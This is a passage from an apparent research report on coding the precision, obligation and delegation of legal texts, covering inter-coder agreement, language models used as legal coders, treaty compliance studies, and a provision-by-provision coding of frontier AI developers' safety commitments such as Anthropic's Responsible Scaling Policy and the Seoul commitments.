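| | Exact standard? | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 45 | 2 |
| Only coder A says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only coder B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both coders say no | 45 | 88 |
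| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

On the first question, each coder says yes half the time, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the provisions. On the second, each coder finds a penalty in only 7 provisions, so chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² ≈ 87%. Most of the 90% agreement comes from provisions that plainly have no penalty. The coders agree on only 2 of the 12 provisions where at least one of them finds a penalty.

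Kappa counts all disagreements equally, which is too harsh for ordered scales. Coding a "somewhat precise" provision as "very precise" is a smaller mistake than coding it as "very vague", and a weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Content analysts often want a value of at least 0.8 and accept about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. These thresholds are conventions, and a code too noisy to rank two treaties may still be good enough to compare two large groups of treaties.

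Coders should score a trial batch separately, and the researcher should calculate agreement for each question before anyone discusses the answers. Agreement after discussion only shows that the coders can settle their differences. If they revise the manual, they need a new batch to test it on, because they will remember the old one.

Random coding errors also weaken any later comparison with behaviour. Suppose states comply with 80% of precise duties and 50% of vague ones, there are equal numbers of each, and coders put 15% of each kind in the wrong group. Measured compliance will then be 75.5% for duties coded as precise and 54.5% for those coded as vague, so a true gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 21.

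### What treaty coders have achieved

The Continent of International Law project has published one of the clearer figures on coder agreement for treaties. Two coders independently answered 375 questions with fixed answers (yes or no, multiple choice, or a number) about each of the project's 234 treaties. Koremenos and Hong report that the coders disagreed on about 15 questions per treaty, or 4%, with a range from 2% to 11%. They call these results excellent.

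The figure is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. Many of the questions ask about features that most treaties probably lack, such as penalties, so coders would often agree on "no" without reading carefully. The average also mixes easy questions with hard ones. If 300 of the 375 questions were too easy to cause any disagreement, all 15 disagreements would fall on the other 75, a rate of 20%.

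Precision is one of the hard questions, and its kappa can be estimated roughly. The third reader who rechecked every precision score left about 85% of them unchanged. If the scores before and after his review both followed the published distribution across the four values (2%, 15%, 53% and 30%), they would agree on about 39% by chance. That gives a kappa of about 0.75, or about 0.79 with partial credit for neighbouring values. Two coders working blind would probably agree less often, because the third reader was correcting scores that two people had already discussed.

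The 4% also does not cover the bargaining problems that Koremenos and Hong use to explain vague wording. Coders infer these problems from a treaty's goals and history, which leaves more room for disagreement than answering most questions about its text.

### Is the European Union precise?

Coders on one team can agree and still reach a conclusion that another team rejects. Abbott and colleagues rated the law of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, high on precision. Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019), in *A Theory of International Organization*, called the EU an "organization with studied imprecision". The two descriptions concern different texts and address different questions.

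| What the scholars assessed | Scholars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Community law in general, as of 2000 | Abbott and colleagues | High precision |
| The competition articles of the 1957 Treaty of Rome | Abbott and colleagues | Low precision |
| The founding contract, as a definition of what the organisation may do | Hooghe and colleagues | Deliberate imprecision |

Abbott and colleagues' table contains both answers because it lists the Community and its original competition rules in separate rows. Most Community law consists of regulations, directives and judgments that came after the treaty. According to *The Institutionalization of the Treaty of Rome*, the treaty set out the new Community in broad outline, and governments, officials and judges filled in the details. Rasmussen similarly describes the Treaties of Rome as setting an agenda on which the Council of Ministers would legislate.

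Hooghe and colleagues study how completely an organisation's founding contract specifies what it can do. An incomplete contract leaves cooperation open-ended, and in *The Basic Set-Up* they associate this kind with organisations that have a general purpose instead of a specific task. According to an earlier paper, *Discovering cooperation* (Marks, Lenz and colleagues, 2014), an incomplete contract makes an organisation more flexible, but its members may understand the deal differently. By this definition, the EU could have thousands of pages of exact rules on food labelling and still be imprecise, because its treaties do not fix in advance how far integration will go.

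The choice of text can greatly change the result, even when coders count correctly. Suppose 5 of a treaty's 20 provisions are precise, as are 784 of the 980 provisions in the laws that its institutions later adopt. A coder who reads only the treaty would report 25% precision, while one who also reads the laws would report 79% (789 of 1,000).

Even the Treaty of Rome alone is precise in some places and vague in others. It set a twelve-year timetable for creating a common market, which is easy to check. It also allowed the Council to take appropriate measures towards the Community's objectives when the treaty had not provided the necessary powers, which is very open-ended. The best-known open-ended phrase, "ever closer union", is in the preamble, which the vague-word count leaves out.

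The right text to code depends on what the code is meant to explain. Hooghe and colleagues want to know why some organisations take on new policy areas, and their model, based on the founding contract and members' shared norms, accounts for more than half of the variation in organisations' policy portfolios over time. The founding contract is a sensible text to code for that question. A researcher who wants to know whether companies can work out their duties should code the regulations. A high kappa within either team would not have shown that the two teams were scoring different texts.

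### Language models as coders

Large language models can now process far more legal text than a team of trained students. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) used them to code laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform many different tasks. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a leading AI developer. Versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus located candidate provisions in the original texts and proposed values for each field in the coding manual. A researcher then checked every provision against its source and confirmed or corrected every field.

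Researchers extracted 116 of the dataset's 587 records (20%) by hand and the other 471, including 98 from translated texts, with the model's help. Each model-assisted record had a confidence flag, and two researchers had to validate any record flagged as low. Outside experts also reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction, and the researchers followed the expert's view when it contradicted the model's output.

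This procedure is good at catching wrong codes for passages the model found, but weaker at catching passages the model missed, because a researcher who only checks the model's proposals never sees them. Missed passages matter here because Schwab and colleagues also record 205 confirmed absences, each a finding that a jurisdiction has no provision on a given subject. They acknowledge that these findings depend on the quality of the search, and that a better-resourced search might overturn them.

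A researcher who sees a proposed value may also accept it more readily than they would have chosen it. Each jurisdiction went to one researcher, so the normal process does not produce two independent codes to compare, and the method description gives no kappa. One could be calculated by recoding a random sample by hand, without showing the coder the model's proposals. The sample should include early records, because the coding manual went through 14 major versions as problems came up.

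Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions are most precise where precision has the least consequence, but this result is sensitive to coding error. Only 5 of the 20 binding instruments (25%) define general-purpose AI or something equivalent, compared with 37 of the other 81 (46%). If four more of the binding instruments turned out to contain a definition, their share would rise to 45% and the gap would nearly disappear.

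### When models disagree

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compared models with each other instead of with a human coder. They asked nine models to turn each of ten EU provisions into a tree of yes-or-no conditions joined by words such as "and" and "or", with a legal result at the top. Claude Opus 4.6 then matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. For each pair of trees, a logic program searched for every combination of facts on which the two trees gave different results. Claude turned some of those combinations into short scenarios that a lawyer could judge.

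The nine models produced 90 trees, which make 360 pairs. Of the 304 pairs with enough shared structure to compare usefully, roughly half gave different results in at least one case. Trees that looked alike were no less likely to disagree, so a reviewer could not have found these disagreements by comparing outlines. The result also depends on which models are chosen, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees differed from the others in 71% of its pairs, compared with 32% for Qwen 3.5.

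One story concerned Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. In the story, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. The article bans such systems, with an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric datasets and "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Eight models split evenly, and the ninth model's tree did not contain the relevant choice.

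| Result | Models | How their trees handle the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7, Mistral Large 3 | Police use is exempt only if the data was lawfully acquired |
| Not prohibited | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1, Qwen 3.5 | Police use is exempt in its own right |

People disagree about this sentence too. Vernie and Grabmair note that the European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil-society groups argue the wording supports a narrower reading.

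Another disagreement came from a mistake in one tree. Under the EU directive on unfair consumer contracts, a term counts as not individually negotiated if the business drafted it in advance. A business that claims it negotiated a standard term has to prove it. Kimi's tree required both advance drafting and the business failing to prove negotiation, while the trees from Claude and GLM accepted either. Vernie and Grabmair conclude that Kimi's tree is wrong because the rule on proof is a procedural safeguard, not an extra condition.

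Coders can disagree because the text is imprecise or because they apply the scale differently. If competent readers disagree about whether a rule covers a particular case, that is evidence of imprecision in the legalization scheme's sense. If two coders agree that a rule is ambiguous but one scores it 2 and the other 3, they disagree about the scale, and the remedy is a better manual.

A researcher could measure imprecision directly as the share of pairs of readers who reach different answers about a case. With eight readers, a 4–4 split means that 16 of the 28 pairs disagree (57%, the highest possible figure), while a 7–1 split means that 7 do (25%). A researcher could also calculate this measure for people with legal training, using the spread of answers within each group in Canfil's satellite experiment.

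For models, this only works after ruling out other causes of disagreement. Vernie and Grabmair gave them only the text of each article, although a lawyer would also read the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), the guidelines and any case law. Recital 30 of the AI Act gives law enforcement as an example of where sorting lawfully acquired biometric data can be useful, and including it might have changed some of the answers. Each model also formalized each article only once, so its answers might change on a second run. In a separate test of how consistently models matched conditions, GPT-5.4 gave inconsistent answers on Article 5 over repeated runs.

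Agreement between models is weak evidence of precision, because they learn from much of the same text and can share a misreading. The method cannot detect an error that both trees contain. Vernie and Grabmair found such an error in the consumer case, where GLM and Kimi both treated advance drafting as the only way a term could count as not individually negotiated. A split between models is better evidence of imprecision if it persists over repeated runs with the surrounding law supplied, and if a lawyer can trace it to words that support both answers. The split over Article 5 would probably pass the second test, but the consumer case would not.

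### Does precise wording help compliance?

Even an accurate precision score may not predict whether states comply, and scholars disagree about whether precision should raise or lower compliance. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep their treaties, and that many apparent violations happen because the terms are ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to comply, or change takes time. On this view, clearer wording should improve compliance, since governments will know what to do and others will be able to see when they have not done it. Koremenos and Hong quote Beth Simmons's related point that precision "reduces the plausible deniability of violation".

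Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin argued in *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics* (2000) that precision can make compliance harder. A steelmaker cannot tell from a promise to "reduce barriers substantially" whether it will lose protection, but if the agreement cuts the steel tariff from 20% to 5% in three years, the company knows what it stands to lose and has time to lobby against the cut. The groups that lose from a trade deal are often small and well organised, so their pressure may lead a government to break the promise or never make it.

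These arguments conflict less than they appear to. Chayes and Chayes are mainly concerned with governments that want to comply but do not know how, and Goldstein and Martin with governments whose voters and industries oppose compliance. Precision should therefore help more where ambiguity is the main obstacle, and less where it lets an organised group see that it is about to lose money. Testing this would require a measure of domestic opposition to each duty as well as the precision score.

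Compliance is also harder to measure when a duty is vague. A coder can easily find a breach of "cut the tariff to 5%" but will struggle to show a breach of "reduce barriers substantially". Vague duties may therefore have better compliance records simply because breaches are harder to prove. It is safer to record what each state did, such as the tariff it charged, and compare that with a fixed benchmark that does not depend on the treaty's wording.

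### Clarity and ratification in war

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow studied how states fighting each other in the twentieth century behaved on matters such as the treatment of prisoners and civilians. Part of the study compared reciprocity, meaning how closely one side's conduct follows the other's, under clearer and less clear legal rules. Morrow separated cases in which both sides had ratified the relevant treaty from cases in which at least one had not.

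| Ratification | Difference in reciprocity between levels of legal clarity |
|---|---|
| At least one side had not ratified | Significant beyond the 0.001 level |
| Both sides had ratified | Not significant, and in the opposite direction to the one expected |

Koremenos and Hong cite these results alongside the argument that courts can make up for imprecise wording. A natural reading is that clarity and obligation partly substitute for each other. Two states that have both accepted a treaty may share enough expectations to respond to each other's conduct even if a rule is loosely worded. Without that mutual commitment, each state needs a clear rule to judge whether the other has broken it.

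A non-significant result does not show that clarity has no effect among states that have ratified, and states that ratify may differ from others in ways that also affect how they fight. Reciprocity differs from compliance, since two armies that both kill their prisoners are reciprocating but not complying.

### The selection problem

States can word treaty duties precisely where they already intend to comply. Suppose a set of treaties has 100 duties. The parties word 50 precisely and would fulfil 45 of them regardless of the wording. They word the other 50 vaguely and would fulfil 20 of them regardless. A researcher would find 90% compliance with precise duties and 40% with vague ones, even though the wording had no effect on compliance.

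Research on obligation, a different dimension, shows how hard this is to resolve. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Simmons found that governments that had accepted this duty restricted payments less often. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that much of the difference arose because the governments that signed up already differed from those that did not. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had looked similar beforehand and still found an effect. The estimated effect of the promise depended on how the researchers adjusted for which governments had signed up.

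Reservations are another form of selection. By Koremenos and Hong's count, 32% of human rights agreements have at least one, compared with 13% of security agreements and 2% or less of economic and environmental ones. They cite research finding that liberal democracies enter more reservations than other states, and explain that these governments want to commit only to duties they can and will keep. A state that opts out of duties it would have broken will have a better compliance record. Anyone measuring compliance should therefore check which duties each state accepted.

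Selection can also hide a real benefit of precision, so a researcher cannot assume that it makes precision look better than it is. If states write their most precise duties where cheating is most tempting, as rival superpowers may do in arms control treaties, compliance with those duties may look poor even though vague wording would have made it worse.

### Firm and flexible wording in one agreement

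One way around the selection problem is to study a text whose drafters did not adapt its wording to what governments wanted. Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram did this in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016), using the Paris Principles of 1991, which are non-binding standards for national human rights institutions, such as commissions that monitor a government's conduct. States had almost no opportunity to weaken the controversial parts, so differences between firm and flexible wording are less likely to reflect what governments already planned to do.

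Linos and Pegram recorded whether institutions in 107 countries had each of 22 safeguards. The Principles state some of these firmly and treat others flexibly, through vague terms, options or caveats. Both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firm terms closely. Authoritarian states ignored the flexible terms or reduced their efforts on them. Linos and Pegram conclude that stating a task flexibly may be no better than leaving it out. If so, negotiators lose much more by compromising on wording than they assume.

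This is the strongest evidence here that wording changes behaviour. The whole text is non-binding, so legal status cannot explain why states followed one provision and not another. The result fits Morrow's finding that clarity matters when states lack a shared legal commitment. It suggests that a coder should not dismiss precision in a non-binding text, even though Abbott and colleagues gave precision the least weight of the three dimensions.

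The study has up to 2,354 pairs of country and safeguard (107 countries and 22 safeguards), but wording can differ only between safeguards, so there are only 22 cases for comparing wording. If the firmly worded safeguards also happened to be cheaper or more familiar, that could explain part of the result. The "flexible" category also combines vague terms, which lower precision, with options and caveats, which lower obligation, so the study cannot show which of the two mattered.

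An international committee of these institutions also grades each one against the Principles. Firm requirements are easier to check than flexible ones, so governments may have followed the firm terms partly because somebody was checking. If so, firm wording might have much less effect in a text that no outsider reviews.

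## Coding frontier AI safety commitments provision by provision

Frontier AI developers make most of their safety promises in texts without legal force. Linos and Pegram's study of the Paris Principles suggests that firm wording can matter even in such texts, so the promises are worth coding. No published study appears to have scored them on obligation, precision and delegation together. Schwab and colleagues come closest, but they coded government texts and did not cover the companies' own policies.

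The eight provisions coded here all concern what a developer must do before it proceeds with a model that may be dangerous. Keeping to one subject makes the comparison fairer. Anthropic, for example, also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. A coder who chose these exact promises would rate Anthropic's policy as far more precise than a coder who chose its promise to delay dangerous models.

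The oldest provision comes from the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which 16 companies accepted. Three provisions are Anthropic's. Two come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, one from version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, and one from version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026). The third is a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive announced as a voluntary step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI's provision is from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's is from its Frontier Safety Framework.

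The other two are public instruments. One is the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign. The other is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Developers revise their texts often, so each row names the version coded.

| Provision | Version | Undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, paragraph IV | May 2024 | Not to develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds |
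| Anthropic, old pause commitment | 2.2, May 2025 | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, current delay commitment | 3.4, July 2026 | If clearly in the lead, to delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Anthropic, waiting period | November 2026 | Not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable models for 14 days after training it |
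| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 | To release a model that has reached a critical capability level only after an internal body finds the safety case adequate |
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | July 2025 | To proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable |
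| SB 53, adherence duty | As enacted in 2025 | To write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk |

### Coding rules

Abbott and Snidal gave no formal criteria for their three levels, so coders have to write their own. The rules used here split obligation into legal force and wording, and precision into the trigger and the response.

| Code | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
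| Legal force | Breaking the promise has no legal consequence in itself | Another law gives the promise some weight | Breaking the promise breaks the law |
| Precision (trigger and response, scored separately) | The developer decides what the words require | An outsider with full access could settle clear cases but not the likely borderline ones | Such an outsider would rarely be in doubt |
| Delegation | Only the developer judges compliance | Outsiders have a defined role but no binding say | A court or regulator can decide |

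Wording has four values. A promise is unconditional if it allows the developer no exceptions. It has an exit if it applies by default but the developer may set it aside in stated circumstances. It is contingent if it applies only once an outside condition holds, and tentative if the developer presents it as a trial or an aim. The condition in an if-then commitment, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability, is part of the promise, so it does not count as an outside condition.

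| Provision | Legal force | Wording | Trigger | Response | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, paragraph IV | Low | Unconditional | Low | High | Low |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Low | Exit | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Low | Contingent | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Low | Tentative | Moderate | High | Low? |
| OpenAI | Low | Exit | Moderate | Low | Low |
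| Google DeepMind | Low | Exit? | Moderate | Low | Low |
| EU Code | Moderate | Unconditional | Low? | High | High |
| SB 53 | High | Unconditional | High | Set by the developer | High |

A question mark after a code means that a second coder could reasonably choose a different one. The codes are all one coder's judgments, so there is no kappa.

### Legal force and wording

The first six rows have low legal force because the companies made the promises voluntarily and no law requires them to keep those particular texts. A company that broke a promise could still be sued if it had misled customers or investors. But the legal wrong would be the deception, so a company that honestly announced a change of mind would not have committed it.

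Databases built for legislation can mislabel company commitments that are in effect but are not law. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, labels its copy of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' text as proposed and not yet enacted, although the companies had already agreed to it. That label suits a bill waiting for a vote, so commitments like these need a separate category.

All six voluntary promises would fall on the bottom two steps of the six-step ladder for obligation, however firm their verbs. Wording is therefore the only part of obligation that distinguishes them. The ladder is also too coarse here because it puts escape clauses and contingent obligations on the same step, although they work in opposite ways for a company watching its rivals.

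OpenAI's promise allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's current promise applies only when the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model.

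Both texts take competitors into account, but uncertainty about rivals affects the two commitments differently. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place if it has not confirmed that a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic has no duty to delay if it lacks clear evidence that it leads.

How to code Google DeepMind's wording is less certain. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This is a broad exit clause with no stated test for when it applies. It was in the introduction and applied to the whole document, so a coder who looked only at the sentence about releasing models would miss it.

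The EU Code uses "will" for all its main undertakings, so "will" is the firmest verb in the document and counts as mandatory, unlike in the Paris Agreement. The Code's legal force is moderate. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to show that they meet the binding duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on companies whose models pose systemic risks.

Anthropic's waiting period has a firm verb ("will not"), but Amodei describes it as an experiment. That description is outside the sentence that contains the promise, but it makes the commitment less firm because a company can end an experiment without breaking its word.

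### Exact responses and vague triggers

An if-then commitment needs two precision codes, one for the trigger and one for the safeguard, because one can be more precise than the other. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's provisions are more precise about the capability that triggers a safeguard than about the safeguard. The reverse is true of the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and Anthropic's waiting period, because "do not deploy" and "wait 14 days" are easy to write exactly but it is harder to specify when they apply.

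Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments is clear that a company may not develop or deploy a model at all if its mitigations cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its mitigations work. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached, so companies need to define them precisely, but the text contains no precise threshold.

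The UK government's press release on the commitments states the trigger even more vaguely. According to the release, companies will not develop or deploy models if the risks "cannot be sufficiently mitigated", whereas the commitment itself refers to keeping risks below thresholds that the companies must set out in advance. A company could be caught breaching its own published threshold, but it could always dispute whether its mitigation was sufficient. Coders should work from the adopted text, not from summaries, even official ones.

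The trigger in the EU Code is coded low because signatories set the criteria for acceptable risk. The code has a question mark because signatories must also justify those criteria and use measurable risk tiers. A coder who scored one signatory's finished framework instead of the Code might well code the trigger as moderate.

OpenAI's trigger is moderately precise. For biological and chemical risks, a model has High capability if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic technical training in making known threats. Experts can apply that test to clear cases, but they may disagree about a model that helps a little. The response it triggers is much less definite. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version had stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections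 on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

In coding terms, that criticism is about precision. OpenAI's wording is still mandatory, and a system with no safeguards at all would clearly break the promise, but the wording doesn't specify how much protection would be enough. The critic's conclusion is reasonable in practice, because a firm duty to do an unspecified amount may not constrain anyone. But a coder who also lowered the obligation code for this reason would count the vagueness twice.

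Averaging the precision scores for trigger and response would hide the difference between the Seoul provision and the old Anthropic commitment. The Seoul provision scores low on its trigger and high on its response, which averages to moderate, and the Anthropic commitment scores moderate on both. If the trigger is vague, the company can decide that nothing needs to happen, whereas if the response is vague, outsiders may know that the company has to act but cannot tell whether it did enough.

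The 14-day waiting period has the most exact number of the eight provisions and is also the easiest to satisfy. It is 16% to 23% of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended in the same essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, called the offer inadequate. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would take AI to a critical level. Six waits would add up to 84 days. His objection is to the provision's stringency, so it is no reason to lower the precision code.

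Even the 14 days are somewhat ambiguous. Developers train models in several stages, and Anthropic could count the days from the end of the first stage or the last. Research to make a model more reliable may also make it more capable. An outsider with access to Anthropic's computing records could still settle most cases, so the response keeps a high code. The trigger, a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", is less exact because models can be better at some tasks and worse at others.

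### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's current delay commitment applies to "highly capable" models, which the company defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research and development. Models cross it if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. They also cross it if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

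Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. To apply this exact-looking number, Anthropic must estimate how fast progress would have been without help from AI, which nobody can observe.

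In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the unredacted version and, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a gain of about 76 times (9 to the power of 1.97) instead of 81. The uncertainty in the baseline is almost certainly larger than this gap.

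METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Informed readers could therefore defend either answer from the same data, which is a sign of imprecision under the scheme, even though the threshold includes a number.

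On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that this model had not met the threshold.

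Both statements can be true, but together they show a gap in the definition. The doubling describes Anthropic's rate of progress across several models, while the delay commitment applies when Anthropic has developed, or will "imminently" develop, a single highly capable model. After the filing, a reader cannot tell from the published text whether such a model exists, is imminent or is still some way off. The trigger therefore has a low code even before considering what competitors are doing.

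### Anthropic's pause commitment before and after version 3.0

The result of a before-and-after comparison depends on which earlier version the coder chooses. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the first version, from 2023, as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate mitigations in place before models reached the next level. Version 2.2, the last before v3.0, was already somewhat softer. If Anthropic could not immediately apply the required ASL-3 safeguards, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and would pause if interim measures fell short.

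A footnote in version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic now describes its previous policy as a commitment made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is a fair description of the main text but omits the footnote, so a coder who relied on Anthropic's summary would code the old promise as unconditional and overstate the change.

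Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what every developer does, and if one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The delay commitment appears in an appendix on competitors. The table shows what each version requires when Anthropic has a model above the relevant threshold but has not yet put the matching safeguards in place.

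| What Anthropic knows about competitors | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Apply the required safeguards or equivalent interim measures, otherwise stop | Delay until a strong argument shows that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models can show that risk is contained | The same | Delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
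| A close competitor has weak safeguards | The same, but Anthropic may lower the safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | The same as in the first row | No duty to delay |

The two versions differ most clearly in the fourth row, which may often describe the actual situation because companies keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to determine which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. OpenAI is a close competitor, so the first row probably does not describe the situation in late 2026. The second row requires strong evidence about every relevant rival.

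Not every duty in the appendix leads to a delay. In a third scenario, if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

Precision fell as well. Version 2.2 required safeguards that met a named standard with published criteria, while version 3.4 calls for a "strong argument". Anthropic wrote that it had found a list of specific controls for future models "overly rigid". This is Kaplow's argument for standards over rules, and it is a serious one when nobody knows which safeguards will work against a model that does not exist yet, but it leaves the company applying a standard to itself.

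Delegation, by contrast, increased. In a post on the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) listed more transparency and accountability among its aims. It must now obtain an external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request a review and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

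The code for delegation is moderate because reviewers can disagree in public but cannot make Anthropic delay a model. In its November review, METR disputed whether the models were below the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's post, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material.

A single score would therefore describe the rewrite badly, because Anthropic weakened the commitment to pause and made the required safeguards less specific but gave outsiders more access to its reasoning. Whether the result is better depends partly on whether the company would have kept the old promise when a rival was about to overtake it, since a conditional promise that a company will keep may be worth more than a firmer one that it would abandon. The codes cannot show whether Anthropic would have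 kept it.

Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 does not settle the question either. According to The Straits Times, the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it, and a voluntary delay does not make pausing a duty.

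### A text that its author can rewrite

A company's power to amend its own policy works like a treaty's withdrawal clause, but usually with fewer restrictions. Parties to the 1963 test-ban treaty must give three months' notice before withdrawing, while a company may not have to give any notice before changing its policy. Anthropic's Board approves changes to the company's policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect.

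Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes were small, and some made the text more exact. Version 3.1, for example, clarified that a reference to "doubling" meant AI progress, not researchers' productivity. But a code for "Anthropic's policy" without a version number could refer to any of the nine texts.

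A precise commitment can prompt its own revision because a breach is easy to see. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required new evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and the next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained, plausibly, that the short interval had forced its teams to favor frequent testing over thorough testing. Under a vaguer promise, such as "regular evaluations", the delay would have gone unnoticed, and the company would have had less reason to change the text.

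A coder can handle this by treating each code for wording as valid only until the text changes, and by recording who approves amendments, how much notice outsiders get and whether the author must give reasons. The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approaches if they publish an update with their reasons. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 requires anyone outside the company to agree to the change.

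Giving authority to a company's own boards, officers or committees does not count as delegation, because they are not third parties. Google DeepMind's framework requires a governance body to approve the safety case, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Both may be useful checks, but neither is delegation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is harder to code because its members are meant to be independent of Anthropic's commercial interests, but its authority comes from Anthropic's own governing documents.

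The embedded evaluators that Anthropic began hosting in 2026 are another borderline case. They come from outside organisations and have access similar to that of employees, so they could probably see whether staff used a new model for research during the 14-day waiting period. But Amodei's promise does not give them authority to rule on compliance, so delegation for this provision is coded as low with a question mark.

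### What an adherence duty changes

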